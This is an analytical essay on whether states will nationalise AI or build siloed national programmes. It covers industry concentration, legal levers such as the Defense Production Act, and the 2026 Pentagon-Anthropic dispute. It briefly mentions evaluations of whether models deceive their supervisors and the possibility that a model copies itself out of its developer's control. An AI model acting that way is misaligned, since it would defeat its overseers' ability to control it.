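# Nationalised and Separate National AI Programmes as a Response to Concentrated AI Power

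## The argument and the terms it uses

A national AI programme is a state's effort to build, own or direct advanced artificial intelligence instead of leaving the work to private companies or buying the results from abroad. Governments have grown interested in such programmes partly because so few organisations can do the work. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), and an even smaller group designs and manufactures the chips that run them. AI concentration means control of frontier models, chips or compute (the specialised processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) by a small number of companies or states.

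One argument starts from AI concentration and ends with a call for international cooperation. It has four premises:

1. A few firms' control of AI threatens state institutions, because the firms come to hold powers that governments regard as their own.
2. Governments respond by taking control of AI or by building their own systems.
3. The resulting programmes fail to coordinate: they race, withhold safety information and repeat one another's work, at serious cost.
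4. Cooperative frameworks, such as joint projects or international rules, would avoid much of that cost.

People tend to accept or reject these as a block, but any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Company power could prove harmless to the state, and governments could take over anyway because they fear a foreign rival.

Even if the threat is real, governments could respond with licences and taxes without taking ownership. Versions of this view appear on both the left and the right of American politics. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece on the progressive site Common Dreams, calls for licensing, independent safety tests and liability. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes broad taxes or generally applicable regulation as far more sensible than public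 ownership.

National programmes could also keep entirely to themselves at little cost, since a team that unknowingly repeats a rival's experiment also checks it.

Finally, governments could be unable to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them, because each believes that whoever builds the most powerful system first can disarm everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing, and expect the leader to use that lead to build weapons nobody else can defend against. A government that believes this has a strong reason to cheat on an agreement and to assume that others will. Some adherents want a non-proliferation deal, but only once their own side is safely ahead.

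If the premise that companies pose a threat is false, the argument loses one motive for takeover, but rivalry between states can supply another. The argument has no solution to the problem it describes if the premise that fails is that some form of cooperation is workable.

### How a frontier model is made

Governments can intervene at several points in the making of a model, and few of those points require them to own anything.

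AI production starts with chips. Running a model requires a huge number of multiplications, and AI chips do many of them at once. Few firms make good AI chips, so a state with authority over those firms can decide who gets them. It usually does this through export controls, legal rules that forbid sellers to send particular goods, software or know-how to particular foreign buyers without a licence. Buyers can get round these controls by renting access to chips held elsewhere. Chinese companies gained remote access to chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, through data centres in Malaysia and other countries, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, and in November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to stop this.

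Developers then install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, where fast connections let them work as one machine. At this stage, a government controls planning permission and access to the electricity grid. It can also build its own data centres or give itself priority access to other people's. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines how a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, might work. She suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, might allow the government to take so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. The result would resemble nationalisation without any transfer of ownership. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the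 Act allows this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Training uses the hardware to produce a model. A model begins as a very large table of random numbers, called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode a good deal of grammar and fact, and some ability to reason. A later phase rewards the model for answers that human raters or automatic checkers prefer, which turns it from a text predictor into a system that follows instructions.

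By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A model with a trillion weights, trained on fifteen trillion tokens of text, therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, this would take one chip about seven thousand years, or thirty thousand chips about three months.

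A project of that size is hard to hide, which makes it a convenient trigger for regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and to disclose the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not require companies to run any specific test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

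Training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, which makes them the obvious target for theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect them from a determined foreign state without government help. A government can offer that help, set security standards for the buildings where the weights are stored or, at the extreme, seize the weights.

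Developers also run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, or what it tends to do, such as deceiving the people supervising it. Tests of a model's tendencies provide evidence about alignment, the degree to which an AI system behaves as its developers intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment in systems more capable than people. There is also no agreed rule for when to test. In September 2025, the companies' own policies called for a new round of tests each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. A government can require tests or run its own, and it can bar a developer from going further until its model passes.

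Release is the last and most visible step. A company may keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, which lets it cut off a user or withdraw the model later. Or it may publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run and nobody can recall. A government can license either kind of release, but waiting until then may be too late, because companies use new models internally first. By the time of release, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, the weights could have been stolen, the developer's own staff could have misused the model, or the model could have copied itself out of the developer's control, conceivably before training had finished.

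### From Hogarth's essay to the debate of 2026

The idea that states would intervene in AI is older than the current generation of models. In *AI Nationalism* (June 2018), the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would force governments to act, because it would redistribute jobs and wealth between countries, change how they fight, and speed up science for whichever countries led. He listed nine possible state responses, roughly from most to least common, starting with research funding, continuing through measures such as buying from domestic companies and blocking foreign takeovers, and ending with nationalisation. He expected governments to work their way down the list.

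Hogarth's test case was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it should buy the company back. He also thought that public spending on AI had hardly begun. Britain was committing around £500 million over several years, while a McKinsey estimate he cited put the largest technology companies' spending on AI at $20–30 billion in 2016. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had grown from no staff in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years, and Hogarth thought a similar mobilisation could increase investment in AI ten- to a hundredfold.

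Hogarth's essay already contains much of the four-premise argument. He foresaw an arms race in which laboratories or countries might "go dark" and stop publishing, which could set off something like a Cold War. In the long run he wanted AI to become a global public good under an international non-profit body, and called for an analogue of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. But he departed from the argument in two places. He observed that seven companies were ahead of any state in machine learning, but attributed the instability mainly to the technology and much less to the companies' power. He also thought national strength could lead to cooperation, because if Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea had their own capabilities, they would have a say in global questions and a shared arrangement would become more likely. This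 is a real challenge to the third premise, though Hogarth said little about why countries that had just built up national champions would later agree to pool them.

Six years after the essay appeared, Matt Davies called it prescient in *A Lost Decade?*, but argued that talk of an arms race had since led British policy in an unproductive direction. Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity, and DeepMind had cited access to compute as one of its reasons for selling. In the United States, the AI Now Institute found the same nationalism in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which insisted that America must win a competition with China.

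The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the plainest official proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that moves defence orders ahead of civilian ones. Despite the wartime language, the two measures leave the companies in private hands and make them contractors.

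The Commission's case rested on rivalry with China. It is therefore weak evidence that governments take over because companies threaten them, and better evidence that they may do so for other reasons. Although there was an appetite for a race, neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much, according to Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners.

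Company power became a much more prominent reason for nationalisation in 2026. Early in the year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI might be better as a government project, but he also thought nationalisation was unlikely on the current trajectory, according to SoylentNews, which drew on *Fortune*. By June President Trump was talking about federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as reported in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies. Euronews' *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (2026) followed in July. The journalist Spencer Ackerman came closest to the first premise in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that oligarchs should not hold it.

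### Ownership, self-reliance and secrecy

These proposals conflate three things that a state can have separately. Public ownership means that the state owns the developer. National self-reliance means that a country can run its AI without another state's permission, and the pursuit of it is usually called sovereign AI. Secrecy means restricting who can see the models, methods and results. A siloed programme is a national programme that shares few or none of its models, data, methods, test results or incident reports with other countries.

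Earlier work makes some of these distinctions. The Russian International Affairs Council, in *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, treats nationalism and nationalisation as two trends that both date from 2018. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) distinguishes policies that advance a country's own AI from policies that hamper foreign AI, intentionally or not. A country can fund a domestic model without obstructing foreign developers, and obstructing them doesn't require the state to own a laboratory.

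GPS, which Hogarth named as a model for what AI should become, shows that public ownership and openness are compatible. The US government owns the satellites, and anyone may use the civilian signal. Other countries still depend on the US government for that signal, so a system can be publicly owned and open without making the countries that use it self-reliant.

China's open-weight models are a closer case. Companies build them, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that their distribution is a deliberate national strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee has its own reasons to describe a rival this way, but the weights are public whatever the motive. The developers are some way from self-reliance if they still seek American chips through third countries and if, as the committee also claims, much of their apparent progress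 comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Publishing the weights does not make a programme fully open, since the developer can still withhold its data and keep failed tests and accidents secret.

The distinction matters most for the third premise. Secrecy leads to withheld warnings, and either secrecy or a wish for self-reliance leads to duplicated work. Public ownership alone doesn't cause either problem. It may still make a programme more secretive, since a government that funds a laboratory to beat a rival has an obvious motive to classify its findings. But private developers can also become secretive for their own reasons. OpenAI was still a non-profit when it said in its 2018 charter, which Hogarth quoted, that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

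## How AI companies' control over the technology threatens state authority

Large companies have always had ways to influence governments. They lobby, employ voters, and can build their next factory elsewhere. In *Digital Disintegration*, Stephen Weymouth (2025) argues that the leading AI companies also have what he calls infrastructural power. Because they control the technical foundations of AI, they can decide who gets access to it and on what terms.

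CUDA, the programming interface that Nvidia supplies for its chips, has become the de facto standard for AI development, so most developers work within rules that Nvidia wrote and can change. Similarly, anyone who wants to use OpenAI's most advanced systems must accept its terms of use. Both sets of rules apply worldwide, although no legislature voted for them.

Weymouth calls such firms "digital warlords". His list covers chips (Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML), cloud computing (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba) and models (OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek). He concedes that these firms don't rule by force. But he argues that warlords flourish where institutions are weak, and that a government can contain them or buy them off without ever fully controlling them.

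States want AI for their armed forces and public services, but private firms control its development. Someone else may adapt a commercial model for drones or cyberwarfare. Firms whose assets are mostly intangible can also move their profits to low-tax countries. After the Second World War, governments were supposed to compensate the people who lost from globalisation. Weymouth thinks compensation can't work when the state's own authority is at risk.

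International rules don't help much either, because governments wrote them to restrain other governments. Under World Trade Organization law, a country can bring a case against another country that breaks its trade commitments, but not against a company such as Nvidia. The agreements that cover parts of the digital economy, such as those on services and intellectual property, mostly protect the firms. They also rely on an old distinction between goods and services, which doesn't fit a humanoid robot that runs a language model, because the robot is a good and also provides a service. Weymouth finds the same mismatch in international tax rules, which assume that companies earn profits where they physically produce things. Talks on reforming those rules have stalled, and some governments have introduced their own digital services taxes.

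Trade law is no better at restraining how governments respond. Most export controls and bans on foreign platforms either fall outside it or are covered by its national security exceptions. Governments can therefore act alone, and many do. But chips, energy, capital and skilled people are spread across different countries, so even a powerful state needs partners. This leads to what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, which are selective alliances of states and firms that control key AI inputs and exclude others.

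The United Arab Emirates' agreement with the United States shows how a techno-bloc works. Emirati authorities agreed to adopt American technology security standards and offered finance and cheap energy. In return they got access to Nvidia's leading chips, along with a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi that American cloud companies will operate with the Emirati firm G42. China builds its own bloc by selling cloud services, fibre-optic cable and surveillance systems as a package. One study that Weymouth cites found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The European Union has few leading AI firms, so it uses its market instead, requiring companies that want European customers to follow its law. A country can belong to more than one bloc.

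Weymouth's description is persuasive, but his causal claim, that states act in order to confront the power of private firms, is less so. His main American example is the October 2022 export controls, which by his own account were meant to restrict China's access to advanced AI. A government unconcerned about Nvidia's power could have imposed the same controls. Two cases outside frontier AI fit his explanation better. One is digital services taxes. The other, which he mentions only in a footnote, is China's treatment of e-commerce platforms. Chinese authorities at first let the platforms fill gaps left by weak institutions, then used competition law against them as their influence grew.

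There is also a gap between Weymouth's conclusion and the second premise of the four-premise argument. Techno-blocs give firms markets, resources and regulatory stability, which he says reinforces the firms' dominance. If he is right, governments will mostly respond to powerful AI companies by partnering with them, and will rarely nationalise them.

### How concentrated the industry is

According to Weymouth, Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs), and TSMC accounts for 65 per cent of the output of the world's foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

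TSMC's share has risen since. The market-research firm TrendForce, Weymouth's source, put it at 64.4 per cent of foundry revenue for 2024 and 69.9 per cent for 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a record 72.5 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 5.9 per cent. Counterpoint Research separately estimates TSMC's share at 73 per cent.

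These figures cover all chips, including those in phones. For the most advanced chips, Samsung is the only other manufacturer, according to Sitaraman and Narechania's 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Both companies need lithography machines that only ASML sells, at $150–200 million each.

The 92 per cent figure for Nvidia overstates its hold on AI as a whole. It comes from IoT Analytics' *The leading generative AI companies* (2025), which measured the $125 billion market for data-centre GPUs. That market excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and capabilities, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's chips still make up most of the world's AI compute.

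Ownership of the chips is becoming more concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data miss some owners, so these figures are approximate.

According to Epoch AI, frontier developers probably use less than half of AI compute, although their share is growing and could become much larger within a few years. A state that nationalised OpenAI now would therefore gain important model weights but only a minority of the world's AI chips.

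### Hammond's opposite worry

Samuel Hammond worries that nobody will control AI. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, he compares AI to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, and asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly owns a pair. People could get used to it, or they could line their walls and underwear with lead. Or the government could ban the glasses and build an inspectorate, the "Leviathan" of the title, big enough to enforce the ban. Most people would never misuse the glasses, but a few who did could force everyone else to live under the rules needed to stop them.

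Hammond explains the danger to the state with an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that firms exist because finding, bargaining with and monitoring outside contractors is costly, and doing the work in-house can be cheaper. Hammond thinks that similar costs determine the size of governments. He cites research which found that the federal bureaucracy in the nineteenth-century United States grew as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor.

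Hammond expects liberal governments to lose ground to private organisations even though, on that reasoning, AI should help the state by making monitoring cheaper still. His reasons are that private organisations adopt AI faster and that constitutional rights bind them less. For example, the police couldn't simply use a near-perfect lie detector on a suspect, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects suspects from having to incriminate themselves. But an employer could run one on a secret recording of a member of staff, and the law against compulsory lie-detector tests at work would be very hard to enforce.

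The third essay gives a timeline of this for a United States whose government barely changes. In the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and civil disputes move to private arbitration. Tax audits collapse as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's finances more complicated. Regulators receive more material than they can process.

Hammond attributes the "global rush to nationalize compute" to cyberattacks and the rising value of AI, not to this breakdown. He gives the rush only part of one sentence and places it in 2024–27, years before the courts and tax office fail. He does predict that governments will be tempted to clamp down once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty, but that would be a crackdown on the people who use AI rather than a takeover of the companies that make it.

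Hammond offers this scenario as informed speculation and supports it largely with historical analogies. For example, he says that in markets like New York, taxis went from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years once Uber and Lyft arrived, and control passed from a public commission to private platforms. The software did spread faster than the regulator responded, but the regulator could still act, and in 2018 New York stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. Hammond's argument about adoption speed and legal limits is stronger than the dates he attaches to it.

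By the 2040s in Hammond's scenario, the power to approve new AI systems has passed from governments to private infrastructure providers. This is much like Weymouth's account of the present. Widely available AI weakens the state, people turn to companies for security and order, and those companies become the gatekeepers.

### Why the diagnosis matters

If the danger is concentration, a government can identify the companies responsible and regulate them. Sitaraman and Narechania propose several rules, mostly taken from the law on railways, telephones and other utilities. Structural separation would stop a cloud company from also selling AI models, so it would have no reason to favour its own. Equal-access rules would let it do both but require it to serve rivals on the same terms as its own AI business. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch providers. The government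 could also run a public cloud alongside the private ones, as it does with schools.

None of this would do much to help a court with ten times its usual number of lawsuits, which would need more staff, its own AI tools and probably simpler procedures. Hammond therefore proposes rebuilding public institutions around AI and dropping functions that AI has made obsolete.

Nationalisation fits the first problem better than the second, though not very well. When a state takes over a dominant AI company, the government replaces the company as gatekeeper and sets the rules. Voters may be able to remove that government, but control of the technology remains concentrated and adds to the state's other powers. Also, only the nationalising state benefits. Germany, for example, is developing an AI system for its public services with OpenAI, which the German firm SAP will host. If the US government took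 over OpenAI, Germany would depend on a foreign government instead of a foreign company.

Nationalising a developer would not stop the spread of models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall them. Nationalising compute would do more, because heavy use of AI needs data centres. But a government could get much of the same effect by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Neither measure would restrict models small enough to run on a home computer.

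A remedy for one threat can also aggravate the other. Open-weight models and interoperability weaken the big firms' control and also give more people access to AI capabilities. Licensing slows the spread but favours companies that can afford to comply. Hammond calls open source an essential check on monopoly by the state or a handful of technology companies, but warns that it could help bring about the Leviathan if dangerous capabilities spread faster than defences.

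### How well the concentration threat holds up

Companies don't keep the best model for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many AI benchmarks, for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

However, that count includes the many times a company has overtaken its own model. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro comes straight after OpenAI's o3. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 times when the lead has passed from one company to another. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

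AI model developers have been overtaking one another, which makes it less likely that a single developer could dictate terms to a government. A ministry that OpenAI turned away could get a model about as good from Google or Anthropic. It would have to go without a comparable model only if all of them refused, which is possible when they are few and subject to the same home government. In chip manufacturing, by contrast, TSMC has kept first place and increased its share over the same period.

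If an AI company refuses to supply a government, the government can also use open-weight models, which match the best closed models after a delay. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

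Catching up also seems to take much less compute than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out less than six months before K2.5 and scored only about two points higher. If this comparison is roughly right, controlling chips does less to stop others from catching up than to stop them from taking the lead.

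DeepSeek is an odd inclusion among Weymouth's warlords because it can't cut off access to weights it has already published, though it could withhold those of its next model. Alibaba published the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through a paid interface of the kind OpenAI uses. A country that relies on open-weight models needs chips to run them and a company, most often a Chinese one, that keeps publishing them. Even a four-month lag may be too long if the newest models can do something decisive, such as break into systems that nobody has yet learned to defend. An average over many benchmarks can't show whether they can.

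Together, turnover and open weights remove much of the threat from model developers, but not the threat from chips and cloud computing. However, some states have more power over these two parts of the industry than over any other. Factories and data centres can't move quickly, so their owners are exposed to measures such as export controls. The Netherlands and Japan, which have leading makers of chipmaking equipment, coordinated their export controls with those of the United States.

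Buyers also have power over their suppliers. Nvidia claims to have had 95 per cent of the Chinese market before American sanctions. In 2025 it had 55 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, while Beijing pushed data centres to use domestic chips. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million of about 4 million AI GPUs that year. The American and Chinese governments together took away much of Nvidia's Chinese market. But Nvidia still shipped about 2.2 million chips to China, so even China's forceful government had not been able to do without the company.

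The first premise is therefore weak for the United States and China, because their AI companies are powerful but so is the state, which can license, tax or prosecute them. It is much stronger for countries that neither make advanced chips nor own much compute. But these countries are also exposed to the US or Chinese government acting through the companies, which a premise about private power does not cover.

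Even the strongest governments are better at restricting AI companies than at replacing them. An export ban can keep a chip out of China, and a fine can punish a cloud provider for favouring its own models, but neither gives the government a frontier model or people who can train the next one. A state that depends on a company's models will also hesitate to use its harshest powers against that company, because shutting it down would cut off the state's own supply.

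## What counts as nationalising AI

Nationalisation usually means the state takes ownership of a company, but ownership is a poor test for AI because a state can control a company without owning it, and owning a stake doesn't always bring control. In December 1917 the US government took over the country's railways to get troops and supplies moving. It ran them for just over two years, but the shareholders kept their shares and the government paid the companies a guaranteed income. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

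A better test is who makes four decisions: which models a developer trains, when it releases them, who gets access, and what those people may use them for. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, takes a similar approach, treating the seizure of a company as the extreme end of a continuum. Under hard nationalisation, the state takes legal ownership or direct management of the company and so makes all four decisions. Under soft nationalisation, a term that came into use in 2024, the company stays private, but the state makes some of the decisions through contracts, access rules and similar levers. The main reason to expect the soft kind in the United States is that the government cares most about a few uses, such as cyber operations and weapons, and can control those without running a chatbot business.

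### A ladder of state control

The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages. It starts with visibility, meaning that the state learns what developers are building through reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. Next comes conditional permission, where some training runs or releases need the state's consent. Under operational integration, companies develop classified models and give the state priority access to hardware. Seizure comes last, if the other measures fail or a crisis intervenes. In terms of the four decisions, the stages look roughly like this:

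| Stage | Training | Release | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Company decides, and tells the state about large runs | Company decides, though the state may test the model first | Company decides | Company sets the terms |
| Conditional permission | Company needs approval for some runs | State can delay or refuse | State can rule out some customers | State can forbid dangerous uses |
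| Operational integration | Company trains some models to the state's order | Some models stay secret | State has priority for models and compute | State sets the terms for its own use |
| Seizure | State decides | State decides | State decides | State decides |

Visibility doesn't transfer any decisions to the state, but the later stages depend on it, because a government can't stop a training run it doesn't know about. Governments also don't have to go through the stages in order. For example, Anthropic's Claude models were running on classified American systems, a form of operational integration, while no statute let the government delay a model's release.

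### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from companies, put government orders ahead of private ones, and finance production. The Biden administration used the Act in its 2023 executive order to require AI companies to report on their work. Priority orders could give the government much more power over these companies, but only under a disputed reading of the Act that lets it claim most of the country's AI compute.

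The Act is less useful for changing how a model behaves. Its regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a version of its model without safeguards is not a product it sells. The government could rewrite the regulations, but most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

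Procurement is simpler. A government can write conditions into its contracts and stop buying from companies that refuse them. But this gives it power only over companies that want its business, and only over the systems it buys.

Eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, could transfer ownership outright. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" for what it takes. Model weights would probably qualify too. But the president would almost certainly need Congress to authorise the taking. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so on his own.

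Compensation for a nationalised company is normally its market value. Investors were discussing trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. A trillion dollars is roughly what the US government spends on defence in a year. Schneier and Sanders also point out that newer models can overtake a frontier model within months, so the weights would lose value quickly. The government would then need staff to build a successor, and it couldn't use eminent domain to make people work for it.

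A frightened enough government might overcome these obstacles. In September 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and nine days later it agreed to take almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG. If most of Congress believed that a company was months away from building a system far more capable than people, it could probably find the money and pass the law. I don't put much weight on the 2008 precedent, though, because those companies were failing and their owners had little to bargain with.

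### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two then disagreed about terms of use, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

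On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the secretary of defense), declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Both laws let him bar Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results on the same facts.

In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws. It found the designation invalid under the statute and also unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under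 FASCSA* explains that the rulings differed mostly because the laws' definitions differ. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", so the majority there required no hostile motive. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy on AI safety.

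The evidence against Anthropic was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court thought it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise says the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. By mid-November Anthropic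 had challenged the ruling.

In this case, the state gained the right to exclude a supplier and to make government contractors do the same, but not the right to use Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June 2026, directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company that signs a military contract on these terms gives up its power to switch the system off if it objects to a mission.

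The memorandum also tells agencies to buy from several vendors, which would make it easier to drop any one of them. Dropping a vendor was apparently not easy in 2026. According to the Cairo Review, reports in early June, three months after the designation, suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

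### Access before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gives the government early access to new models if their developers agree. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and well before any public release. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

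An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final version shortened the period. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

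The order leaves decisions about release with developers. They can decline to take part, and the order does not let the government block a model that does badly in its tests. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, though Congress remains free to create a licensing system.

Trump's order is weaker than Biden's reporting duties because it is voluntary, but stronger in that participating companies give the government access to their models. The government therefore doesn't have to rely on the companies' own accounts of them.

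The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observes that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutional machinery. Companies may also feel less free in practice than the text implies. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and continuous consultation around major launches. A temporary government directive in June that restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model must have strengthened that belief. Such an expectation is hard to place on the ladder. It works like conditional permission as long as companies fear the consequences of ignoring it, but they have no formal decision to appeal.

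Some developers are asking for full conditional permission, which would cover both training and release. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the government should have authority to block either one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He also suggested mandatory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", since small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large ones can. Amodei had published his first essay on the subject in September, and eleven weeks later there were no new laws.

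### Public shares in AI companies

Public ownership had more political support in 2026 than it had had in years. In June, President Trump told reporters that federal stakes in the leading developers would make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", but Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times.

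How much control the government would gain from its shares depends on the votes they carry. If the half that Senator Sanders wants came with exactly half of the votes, the government could block anything that needs shareholder approval, but it could not pass anything alone. Shares don't always carry equal votes, though. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with a much smaller part of the stock, because his shares carry ten votes each. Shareholders don't usually vote on whether to train or release a model, so the government would have to use its votes to choose directors, who could then appoint managers willing to do as it wished.

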